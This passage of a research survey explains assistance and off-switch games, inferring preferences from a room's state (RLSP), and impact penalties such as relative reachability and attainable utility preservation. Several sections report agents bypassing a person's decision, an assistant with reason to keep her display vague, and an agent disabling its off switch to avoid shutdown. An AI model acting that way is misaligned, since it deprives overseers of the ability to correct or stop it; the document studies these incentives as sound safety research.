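She loses an average of 0.14 with the manual and 0.07 with the summary, so she earns about 3.86 and 3.93 respectively. The manual makes her slightly more careful when the difference is large, but much more careless when it is small.

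A channel for messages doesn't remove this incentive, because the summary helps by leaving out details. The incentive disappears if she is perfectly rational, since she then chooses correctly with either text, or if she is erratic enough. At β = 0.5, for example, she earns 3.71 with the manual and 3.52 with the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that withholding details helps when β is large enough, provided that the details affect only how much better the best option is, not which option is best.

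The paper suggests intuitively that a long manual is easier to misread than a summary. That may well be true, but the Boltzmann formula does not include length. The calculated effect comes entirely from the assumption that people make more mistakes when they know that less is at stake. The paper leaves tests with human participants and other models of human error to future work.

### How much to hide

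Hiding options can also destroy information that only the person has. Emmons and colleagues simulated this trade-off with five products, each worth the sum of two qualities that are random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees only the first quality, and the assistant sees the second quality of some products. The assistant hides a fixed number of products with the lowest expected second quality, and the person chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann formula.

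The average payoffs in the two extreme cases are easy to calculate. Here the assistant sees the second quality of two products.

| Products hidden | She chooses at random | She always picks the best first quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The assistant should hide four products if she chooses at random, which amounts to choosing for her, but only one if she chooses well. Simulations with 30,000 trials per setting showed the same pattern, and also that the assistant has more reason to hide products when it has more private information. An assistant that sees none of the second qualities should hide nothing. When she chooses well, an assistant that sees all five does best by hiding two or three, for an average of 1.42.

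### Bypassing the off switch

An assistant with private information may also do better by not letting the person decide. In the original off-switch game, waiting for a rational person's decision is never worse than acting, because she knows what the action is worth. But in Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game, each player has only a private observation of the state. The assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the assistant off.

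In their example, the assistant has some code that would delete files for the person. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code is of a legacy or a modern type, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
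| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1. The optimal assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. Her answers stay the same, but they are now always right because the assistant asks her only about modern code. The average payoff rises to 1.75, even though the assistant sometimes runs code that she would have stopped had she known its type.

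Garber and colleagues worry about this result even though both players are rational and have the same objective. Their reason is that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about, so an assistant that bypasses her to maximise it may do something she doesn't want.

### More information, less deference

The assistant could solve this by telling her the type of code. She would then make the right decision every time, so the average payoff would rise to 2 and the assistant could always wait. But if she tells the assistant her version instead, the payoff is also 2 and the assistant never needs to wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one player's observations add nothing to what the other knows about the state, some optimal pair of policies leaves every decision to the better-informed player. This holds even if neither player knows the whole state. A designer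 who wants the person to stay in charge should therefore make sure she gets the assistant's information.

Between these extremes, more information or more messages never lower the payoff of the optimal pair, but they can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the file example, the versions are 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and the code is type A or B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
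| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of her version, the assistant always waits, she agrees only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, she can also agree on version 1.1. Agreeing on version 1.1 and refusing on version 1.0 are both right for type B and wrong for type A, so the assistant waits only with type B and runs type A without asking. The average payoff rises to 1.33, compared with 1.17 if it always waited.

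Giving the assistant less information can also lower the payoff. In another example, an assistant offers to fix a programmer's bugs, which helps novices but can make things worse for experts. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks first unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, and the average payoff falls from 1.83 to 1.67. The effects of limiting communication are just as unpredictable. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the assistant more possible messages, or the person fewer, can make the assistant wait less often.

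In some of these examples, the assistant's decision to wait gives the person information. This doesn't fully explain why more information can reduce deference, because that can happen even when the person draws no conclusions from being asked. With such a person, more information can also reduce the payoff. In one example, a more precise view of the state lowers the average payoff from 0.5 to 0.33, so an assistant that controlled her display would have a reason to keep it vague.

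All these games last one round, asking carries no penalty, and the person makes no mistakes. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in the real world.

### When she doesn't treat a question as a warning

A robot may gain nothing by asking a person for approval if she infers nothing from being asked. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf when its sensors show that a bracket is broken and the stack will probably fall. For an operator who cares about safety, taking the item is worth −840 if the bracket is broken and +430 if it is sound. She can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is broken, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve. Asking her reduces the payoff by 100. If being asked doesn't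 change her estimate, she will still approve, so the robot takes the item without asking and the stack probably falls.

If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, she stops it as soon as it asks. The robot should then ask whenever it sees at least a 12 per cent chance that she is an operator who would want to stop it. Its questions signal danger only if they are rare. If an assistant asks before every action, like the household robot that asks before it picks up a mug, she can't infer danger from a question.

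The example depends partly on the robot having only two choices, to go ahead or to ask, as in *The Oversight Game* (2025), which supplied the basic set-up. Garber and colleagues also let the assistant switch itself off, and a robot with that option might leave the item on the shelf.

Over several rounds, the operator may learn about the danger by seeing stacks fall. The robot can also ask immediately, even though she will approve this time, so that she takes the warning into account in later rounds. Tong proves that always asking about a dangerous action is better than never asking if the chance that she would want to stop it is above 0.12/γ, or about 13 per cent when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best way to combine warnings with learning from accidents is still unknown.

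## Reading what people want left alone from the state of the world

In the games so far, the assistant learns what a person wants from what she does after the game begins, such as her orders, her answers and her choice of ingredients. But it also sees the room it starts in. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that people who have lived in a room have already arranged it largely as they like it, so the state of the room is evidence about their preferences, and collecting it takes none of their time.

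This evidence is especially useful for working out what to leave alone. People seldom mention such preferences, because the world usually satisfies them already. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) describe a robot waiter whose designer specified a reward of 1 point for every dish served. To earn points faster, the robot might leave dirt and oil on the furniture, knock over a cabinet of wine bottles, or split dishes into smaller ones to have more to serve. A designer can easily forget to rule out these side effects, since the furniture is normally clean and the cabinet upright.

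### An unbroken vase

Suppose a robot has to cross Alice's living room and a vase stands in the way. At first, the robot considers it equally likely that she cares about the vase and that she doesn't. If she cares, there is a 10 per cent chance that she would have broken it by now. If she doesn't, the chance is 50 per cent. The vase is intact, so the probability that she cares rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64.

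The longer a vase survives, the stronger the evidence that people want it left alone. If they have a 10 per cent chance of breaking it in any one month when they care about it and a 50 per cent chance when they don't, and both cases are equally likely at the start, then five months of survival raises the probability that they care to 95 per cent.

But if Alice never goes near the vase, it will be intact whether she cares about it or not, and the robot's belief stays at 50 per cent. Dust on the vase is just as uninformative, because it settles without any effort from her. Apples don't get into a basket by themselves, so if the robot sees a full basket beside an apple tree, it can infer that she wants apples.

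The formal assistance game can represent this kind of evidence because its prior P₀ is a joint distribution over the starting state and θ. Some starting states can therefore be more likely under one θ than under another. The difficulty is working out how much more likely they are.

### Simulating the past

Shah and colleagues do this with an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It assumes that Alice acted alone for T steps before the robot arrived, starting in state s₋T and ending in the state s₀ that the robot now sees. Her reward in each state is θ · f(s), where f(s) is a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and θ gives the weight of each. She is Boltzmann-rational, so she usually avoids costly mistakes. The probability that she would leave the room in state s₀ is a sum over every past that ends there:

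p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋T, a₋T, …, s₋₁, a₋₁, s₀ | θ)

RLSP looks for the θ that makes s₀ most probable, with a prior that favours small weights. It repeatedly adjusts θ in the direction of the gradient, which is

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | s₀, θ) ∇ ln p(past, s₀ | θ)

Each term contains the change in θ that would make one possible past more likely, as if that past were a demonstration in ordinary IRL. The first factor weights this change by the probability of that past, given s₀ and the current θ. If each action has only one possible result, the IRL gradient for a single past is the total of each feature along that past, minus the average total for someone with the current θ who starts from the same state.

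For example, suppose Alice has taken one step along one of two equally convenient paths, one of which leads over the vase, and the vase is intact. RLSP starts with a weight of 0 on broken vases. Someone with that weight would break the vase half the time, but Alice must have taken the other path. The gradient is therefore 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the weight becomes negative. Without a prior, the weight would keep falling, because a lower weight always makes an intact vase slightly more likely. With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, it settles at about −0.4.

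Listing every past is impractical even on a small grid. If Alice has five possible actions at each step, 20 steps allow about 95 trillion sequences. RLSP avoids this by working one time step at a time and adding up the contributions of all the pasts that reach the same state. Shah and colleagues also tried a sampling method that estimates a full belief about θ, but it was slower and noisier. Such a belief would have let the robot ask Alice about the features it was least sure of.

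The inferred reward makes a poor objective by itself. RLSP picks it to explain why Alice ended up in s₀, so it usually ranks s₀ above every other state, and a robot that maximised it would mostly do nothing. The robot therefore maximises

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

where θ_Alice is the inferred reward, θ_spec is the specified reward, and λ sets how much the specified reward counts. Adding the two is a simple choice among several possible ways to merge them.

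### Trains, apples and batteries

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP on small grids. In most of them, the specified reward tells the robot to go to a purple door and omits something else Alice cares about. They compared RLSP with three methods. One follows the specified reward alone, and another adds a penalty for any change in the features of s₀. The third, relative reachability, penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

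| Environment | Specified reward alone | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy version | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard version | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
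| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the first environment, Alice has walked to a different door without breaking the vase. RLSP infers a negative weight on broken vases, so the robot walks around the vase. RLSP also infers that Alice slightly likes carpets, only because most of the routes she could have taken cross one. Both penalties also protect the vase, since breaking it changes a feature and can't be undone.

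The second environment adds a toy train that runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. Under the penalty for changed features, the robot immediately breaks the train to stop its location from changing. RLSP puts no weight on the train's location, because the train would have moved whatever Alice wanted. Relative reachability also avoids breaking the train, since a broken train can't be repaired.

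In the apple environment, the specified reward is zero, so the robot has to infer its task from s₀. The basket was empty at the start and now holds two apples. RLSP infers that Alice wants apples in the basket, so the robot picks more. With either penalty, the robot harvests nothing.

The battery environment tests whether the robot can recognise a side effect that Alice would welcome. A toy train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery every ten steps. Alice started with two batteries and has one left, and the train is still running. The specified reward covers both the train and the door in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version. Both penalties treat using up the last battery as damage, so a robot with either penalty lets the train stop in the hard version. With RLSP, the robot infers that Alice wants the train to run and delivers the battery. It also wrongly infers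 that she dislikes batteries, because the evidence barely distinguishes the two preferences. This mistake is harmless here, but it would matter if the robot could throw batteries away.

RLSP fails in the last environment for the reason given in the Bayes example. Alice's shortest route doesn't pass the vase, so she could only have broken it by taking a long detour. Such a detour is so improbable that the intact vase hardly affects the inferred reward. The robot's route leads over the vase, so the robot breaks it. The two penalties work because they don't depend on what Alice did.

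Shah and colleagues built each grid to illustrate one property, so the number of successes doesn't show how often RLSP would work in a real home. But the two kinds of method have different weaknesses. The penalties discourage even changes that Alice would want, while RLSP can't protect anything she never had a chance to damage.

### What the robot doesn't know about Alice's past

In these tests, the robot knew where Alice and every object had started. When Shah and colleagues instead made all starting states equally likely, RLSP still worked well and even spared the far-away vase, but its weight on broken vases in the first environment became smaller.

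The Bayes example explains both results. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Alice's route took her past the vase. The probability that the vase is intact is then 0.95 if she cares and 0.75 if she doesn't, so the robot's belief that she cares rises from 50 to 56 per cent. It would rise to 64 per cent if the robot knew she had passed the vase, and stay at 50 per cent if it knew she hadn't. The far-away vase survives because the robot thinks Alice may have deliberately avoided breaking it.

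The robot also has to assume a value for T. If the value is too small, the robot learns little, because one or two steps could have served many goals. If it is too large, the robot still learns what not to break, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that people want it intact. But the robot becomes worse at inferring tasks, because it would conclude that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps didn't want apples very much. In the tests, a robot with the wrong T did no worse than one that ignored the inferred reward.

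Shah and colleagues warn that this may be true only of their grids, because people make long plans and the robot may see only part of one. RLSP treats s₀ as the end of whatever Alice was doing, so a robot that arrives halfway through a redecoration could infer that its owner wants the furniture kept under dust sheets.

They also describe two of their assumptions as unrealistic. One is that the robot knows how the world works, which it needs to separate what Alice caused from what would have happened anyway. If it didn't know that dust settles by itself, it might conclude that she likes dusty vases. The other is that somebody has written the list of features by hand, and has already included broken vases as something that might matter. Without such a list, the reward that best explains a single state could be a reward for being in exactly that state.

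### Running a simulation backwards

In a more complex environment, an algorithm can't go through every state. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, instead sample possible pasts by starting from s₀ and simulating backwards. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to guess which action came last and another to guess the state before that action. A third network learns the features by turning each state into 30 numbers from which it can reconstruct that state. Each update of θ has three steps:

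1. Simulate backwards from s₀ and add up the features along the way.
2. From the point where that simulated past begins, simulate forwards with a policy trained on the current θ, and add up the features again.
3. Change θ in proportion to the first total minus the second.

If the current θ rewards breaking vases, the forward simulation breaks the vase while the backward one ends with it intact, so the update lowers the reward for broken vases. θ stops changing when the totals from the two simulations match.

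Deep RLSP removes only part of the need to know how the world works, because its forward simulations still require an accurate simulator. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned model, the resulting behaviour didn't transfer to the real environment. Errors in the backward simulation also accumulate, so they started by simulating one step into the past and went no further than ten.

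They tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The observed states came from a controller trained on the true reward, which Deep RLSP never saw. For comparison, a simpler method ignored the past and rewarded any state whose features resembled those of the observed one. GAIL, an imitation-learning method, also received an action and the next state. The table gives the average true reward when each method started from one observed state.

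| Task | Controller trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance to the observed state | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| "Cheetah" running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| "Cheetah" running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| One-legged hopper | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Simulating the past didn't help in three of the four tasks. The simpler method had the higher average for running and hopping, probably because one state is enough to identify those tasks. In MuJoCo, a state includes the speed of every joint, which is more than a robot can learn from looking at a tidy room. The averages come from only three runs, and some are very uncertain. The pole average of 303 has a standard error of 299. The hopper's score also depends on how falls are counted. When a fall ended the episode instead of reducing the score,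 Deep RLSP scored 68 and GAIL 991, because the Deep RLSP hopper jumped but often fell, while GAIL's stood still or fell slowly.

Simulating the past helped more with unusual skills. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned fairly well to balance the cheetah on its front leg, while nothing the simpler method produced looked like the original skill. For jumping, Deep RLSP produced erratic hops from one state and came close to the original skill from 50. It also matched RLSP's behaviour on the original grids, using the hand-made features, whereas the simpler method failed on several of them. The simpler method failed in the vase room partly because the feature list happened to count broken vases. The room had none, so a reward for resembling it gave vases no weight.

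Lindner and colleagues also found that some of the learned rewards worked only under light optimisation. When they trained new controllers more thoroughly on the rewards inferred from the two skills, the jumping became very erratic and the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. For the grids, they found no clear way to weight the inferred reward against the specified one. They increased the weight on the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed, which made sense only because they knew that the specified reward would lead to bad behaviour, information a household robot wouldn't have.

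### From simulated pasts to fridges and phones

Little work has followed directly from RLSP. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) comes closest in method. Its algorithm uses a single snapshot to infer where somebody is going. It too samples paths backwards, using techniques from computer graphics for tracing light from the camera back to its source. It needs about 10 samples per goal, compared with more than 300,000 for an earlier method. Its conclusions matched people's judgements in three studies, such as the inference that a figure next to a green key wants the blue gem behind a locked door. The algorithm assumes that the snapshot is equally likely to come from any point along the path, whereas RLSP treats the observed state as the end of the path. But it infers only the person's destination, not what they would want left undisturbed on the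 way.

Robotics researchers have studied the narrower question of where a particular household keeps its things. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 people to each arrange six sets of objects in a virtual pantry, fridge or similar space. A robot then had to put away further objects as that person would. The best system used a language model given both earlier arrangements and the current, partly filled space, and it chose the right surface for 59 per cent of the objects. A language-model system given only one earlier arrangement reached 44 per cent, and a system that used only the current state reached 37 per cent at best. The current state alone seems to be weak evidence, although the last system also lacked a language model's general knowledge of where things belong.

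None of these systems simulates the past or accounts for how much effort an arrangement took. They learn where the peanut butter goes but not how much its owner would mind if it went somewhere else. When 108 online raters judged the results, they often tolerated a different placement.

An AI agent that works on a phone or computer can infer what people want left alone from the contents of the device. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 language models on 205 simulated requests with unstated requirements. In one, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space. Active projects and files without backups should stay, and the agent has to find out which these are. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of the scenarios. This score understates how well models handle ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only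 scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

RLSP started without knowing that people dislike broken vases, but a language model has already learned this from text and doesn't need to infer it from Alice's room. The state of the room can still reveal preferences particular to Alice, for example if she has kept a cracked cup for years.

### Neglect, accident and other people's power

The state of a home also reflects what its occupants neglected, damaged by accident or had no power to change. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Suppose a robot initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob likes a tidy room. It expects someone who likes tidiness to have a messy room 10 per cent of the time, and someone who doesn't to have one 80 per cent of the time. After seeing the mess, the robot lowers its estimate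 of the chance that Bob likes tidiness to 11 per cent.

Now suppose the robot allows a 70 per cent chance that Bob has been too busy to clean, in which case his room would be messy 80 per cent of the time whatever his preferences. Its belief then falls only to 42 per cent. This is more reasonable, but the robot can't tell from the room how busy he has been. The same evidence fits different combinations of wants and limitations, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued about behaviour in general.

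If Bob then asks the robot to clean, his request conflicts with the inferred reward, which favours the room as it is. If λ is too small, the robot would leave the mess alone. Shah and Krasheninnikov would prefer a robot that notices such conflicts and asks what to do, but RLSP just adds the two rewards.

Accidents can mislead the robot even more. In the Bayes example, a broken vase would lower the robot's belief that Alice cares from 50 to 17 per cent, although one in ten people who care would have broken it. Similarly, a single coffee mug left in the fridge can distort how Ramachandruni and Chernova's best system summarises the owner's preferences.

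Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, tested this by misplacing objects in simulated rooms. With two of ten objects in the wrong place, their system's accuracy fell from 35.9 to 35.4 per cent, while a version of the earlier language-model system fell from 24.3 to 22.9 per cent. The low starting accuracy makes these small drops less reassuring, and a language model had generated the rooms and their owners' habits. The misplacements were also one-off changes to the current room, whereas a busy person may leave the same things undone every week, and a robot that watches that person for longer will only become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

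RLSP can miss things that people value but did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People need it, but RLSP would not infer that they want it, because they didn't put it there. The researchers consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

People also live with arrangements they would change if they could. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats the present state of the world as a choice that people have made, like a demonstration or a correction. Its example is a row of shoes by the entrance, which somebody must have made the effort to line up. The options in this model are all the states the world could be in, and the paper warns that a robot can learn the wrong reward if it is mistaken about which options a person had. For example, a robot might infer that a tenant prefers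 bare walls when the landlord forbids drilling holes.

RLSP assumes that one person produced the state. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that in reality many people act at once and limit what the others can do, and they expect that this will require new algorithms. Shah and Krasheninnikov think having several people could help. If people pursue different tasks but all keep the vases intact, a robot could separate the preferences they share from their individual tasks. That would work for vases, which hardly anyone wants broken, but not for a shared kitchen where the tallest flatmate has put everything on the top shelf. A robot that took this arrangement as everyone's preference would keep putting things back out of the others' reach.

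## Penalising change, asking first and protecting other people's options

To read people's preferences from the state of a room, a robot has to know who lived there and what they were able to change. A cruder approach needs neither. It assumes that most changes the designer didn't ask for are unwelcome, and charges the robot for making them. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most proposals of this kind as

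R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, s′)

Here R_spec is the specified reward and s′ is the baseline, the state the world would have been in by default. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the actual state s and the baseline, and λ sets how much that distance reduces the reward.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that must break eggs to make an omelette with one that can cross a room without breaking a vase. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out breaking either the eggs or the vase. With a suitable penalty coefficient λ, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through the vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

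### Keeping states within reach

An obvious deviation measure, whether the robot can still get back to the baseline state, doesn't distinguish small damage from large. In one grid test, a box blocks the robot's way. Pushing the box down wedges it in a corner for good. Pushing it to the right keeps it movable, but the robot ends up on the other side and can't restore the exact starting position. Both moves incur the maximum penalty, so the robot takes the shorter route and wedges the box.

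Relative reachability looks at every state, not just the baseline. Let reach(x, y) be the highest expected value of γ^N that the robot can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes from x to y. This is 0 if the robot can never get to y. The penalty is the average loss of reachability:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0 )

The sum is over all states y. Pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it to the right, so the robot now pushes it to the right.

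The penalty grows more slowly as the damage increases. Suppose a room has ten vases, γ = 1, and states differ only in which vases are intact. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and the robot can reach all of them at first by breaking vases. After it breaks one vase, half the states are out of reach and the penalty is 0.5. The second vase adds 0.25 and the tenth adds only 0.001, so a robot that has already broken several has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, but then the designer again needs to know something about people's preferences. Computing the measure exactly is also impractical beyond small grids, because it compares every pair of states, and ten vases already give more than a million pairs.

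### Keeping other goals attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which don't have to include the true one. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), charges an action for changing how well the agent could pursue each of these other goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

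Qᵢ is an action's value under the i-th auxiliary reward, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where the division makes the scale of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. Imagine a factory robot with two auxiliary goals, painting vases and keeping the floor clean, each worth 10 if it does nothing. A shortcut would knock over a tin of paint and lower these values to 9 and 5. The penalty is 6 out of 20, or 0.3. With λ = 0.67, the shortcut costs the robot 0.2, so it goes the long way round unless the shortcut gains more than that.

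AUP uses the absolute value so that it also penalises the agent for becoming more capable. Suppose that people are about to switch the agent off and it could disable the switch. One auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step that the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch is worth 250 points under this reward and doing nothing is worth 1. A penalty only for lost abilities would be zero here, while AUP penalises the change of 249. Turner and colleagues point out that this doesn't depend on a correct list of possible human rewards. Carey found that dependence to be a weak point of assistance games.

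The comparison is less reliable when the agent still has time to disable the switch later. Two steps before the shutdown, it could do nothing now and disable the switch at the next step, so the two values are 250 and 249 and the penalty nearly vanishes. To correct this, the agent has to simulate doing nothing for several steps after each option and compare the results. That requires a model of the environment, and in the tests, a version of AUP without a model disabled the switch.

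The auxiliary rewards can even be random numbers. In small grid worlds, as few as five random reward functions were enough to stop the agent from wedging a crate in a corner. Turner and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between goals, since a crate that nobody can move hinders most things an agent might want to do.

The same correlation means that too large a λ stops the agent from working. In these tests, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the agent could no longer obtain any auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing was therefore exactly λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of useful values can be so narrow that a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps skips it, going straight from an agent that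 does nothing to one that does damage.

### Leaving later tasks possible

Side effects matter partly because people will want something else done in the same place afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turn this into a reward:

r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^N]

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state i, N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach i from s, and β sets the importance of future tasks. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, with 1 − γ interpreted as the chance that the task ends at any given step. The formula closely resembles the one for an assistance game in which the person reveals θ at a random moment.

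By itself, this reward makes the agent disrupt what other people are doing, which is called interference. For example, a robot works in a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries plates to a hungry customer. Somebody might later ask the robot to bring one of these plates to the counter, which would take two steps. With γ = 0.9, that task is worth 0.81 if the plate is still full and 0 if the customer has eaten the sushi, so the robot takes the plate off the belt before the customer gets it. In a world with only two states, before and after an irreversible event, the agent will prevent the event unless it considers the later state at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely to be its next goal as the earlier one, or 100 times as likely when γ = 0.99.

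The remedy is a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, which an imaginary second agent follows from the start. The reward for each future task becomes

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[ γ^max(N, N′) ]

where N′ is the number of steps that the second agent would need from its own state s′. If the second agent has done nothing, the customer has eaten the sushi, N′ is infinite and the task is worth 0 whatever the robot does. It has no reason to touch the plate. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes every incentive to interfere if actions have certain results. In that case the reward also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

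The table shows the average number of unwanted events per episode in the grid tests. In the last two columns, the agent collects coins and may push boxes into positions where nobody can move them.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase hit | Box in corner | Two boxes stuck | Three boxes stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
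| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle three, but still left about a third of the boxes stuck.

Chance makes the baseline harder to define. If a visitor has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase, the robot should let it fall if the visitor would have knocked it over anyway, and keep it intact otherwise. The robot therefore has to know what this particular visitor would have done. A simulator can replay the same random numbers with and without the robot, but this is impossible in a real living room.

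### What would have happened anyway

Every one of these penalties needs a baseline, and each of the usual choices makes the agent do something silly.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world as it found it | it takes the customer's sushi |
| Inaction | the world if it had never acted | it rescues a vase, then puts it back in danger |
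| Stepwise inaction | the world if it had skipped its last action | it leaves a door open and the wind breaks a vase |

The second row shows a behaviour called offsetting. A vase is travelling along a belt and will fall off the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. If the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain, the agent does best by collecting its 50 points and putting the vase back on the belt. Relative reachability with γ = 1 avoids this because the agent can still break the vase after rescuing it, so the rescue puts nothing out of reach.

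Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. This baseline penalises the agent once for each action, at the time of the action, and undoing the action doesn't cancel the penalty. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability and attainable utility both passed the sushi, vase and box tests with this baseline. But they had picked λ for each test by checking which value produced the best behaviour, and a designer who doesn't know what the side effects will be can't do that.

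But people do want some offsetting. For example, if a robot goes out shopping and leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the robot for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. The plain inaction baseline does give it a reason to.

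Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to the inaction baseline in 2020. They suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that it has no reason to undo its real work. The agent would earn nothing while the vase was back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to do this may also make the agent ignore harm done after the task is finished. They add that many tasks have no clear end, and that an agent which keeps earning rewards for finished work has a reason to avoid being switched off. They would rather use a graph of causes and effects to separate the consequences of the task from everything else the agent causes. That could work for tasks with a definite goal state, but they have no version for other tasks.

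Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline, either. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes, and the crash would spill any coffee in the car. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing, so it gives the car no reason to avoid spilling coffee on the seats. Designers could use "follow the road" as the baseline instead, but then they would need a new baseline for every kind of task.

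### Changes that people want

A penalty on change also discourages improvements. The robot with the apple tree, for example, harvested nothing under either penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller earns points for production and loses points for the mass of waste the plant releases. If one reaction gives off five tonnes of oxygen and another gives off one tonne of poison, the controller chooses the second. No value of λ corrects this, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low value leaves the poisonous reaction in use. If the controller found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would discourage that too.

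The problem with penalising change gets worse as systems get better at prediction. In a chaotic environment, almost any action changes the details of next month's weather, so an agent that could foresee those changes would be penalised for almost everything it did. To avoid this, the measure must distinguish a hurricane from a different pattern of drizzle, which requires knowing what people care about. With attainable utility, designers can choose auxiliary rewards that reflect this knowledge, but they are then writing down preferences again and can leave things out.

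Lindner and colleagues also suggest a more modest use for these measures. A high penalty could tell the agent to stop and ask.

### Asking for permission

People would soon tire of a robot that asked about everything it might disturb. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh work out which questions are worth interrupting someone for. They describe the world by its features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is shut. The robot sorts these into free features, which may change; locked features, which must not; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until somebody tells it otherwise.

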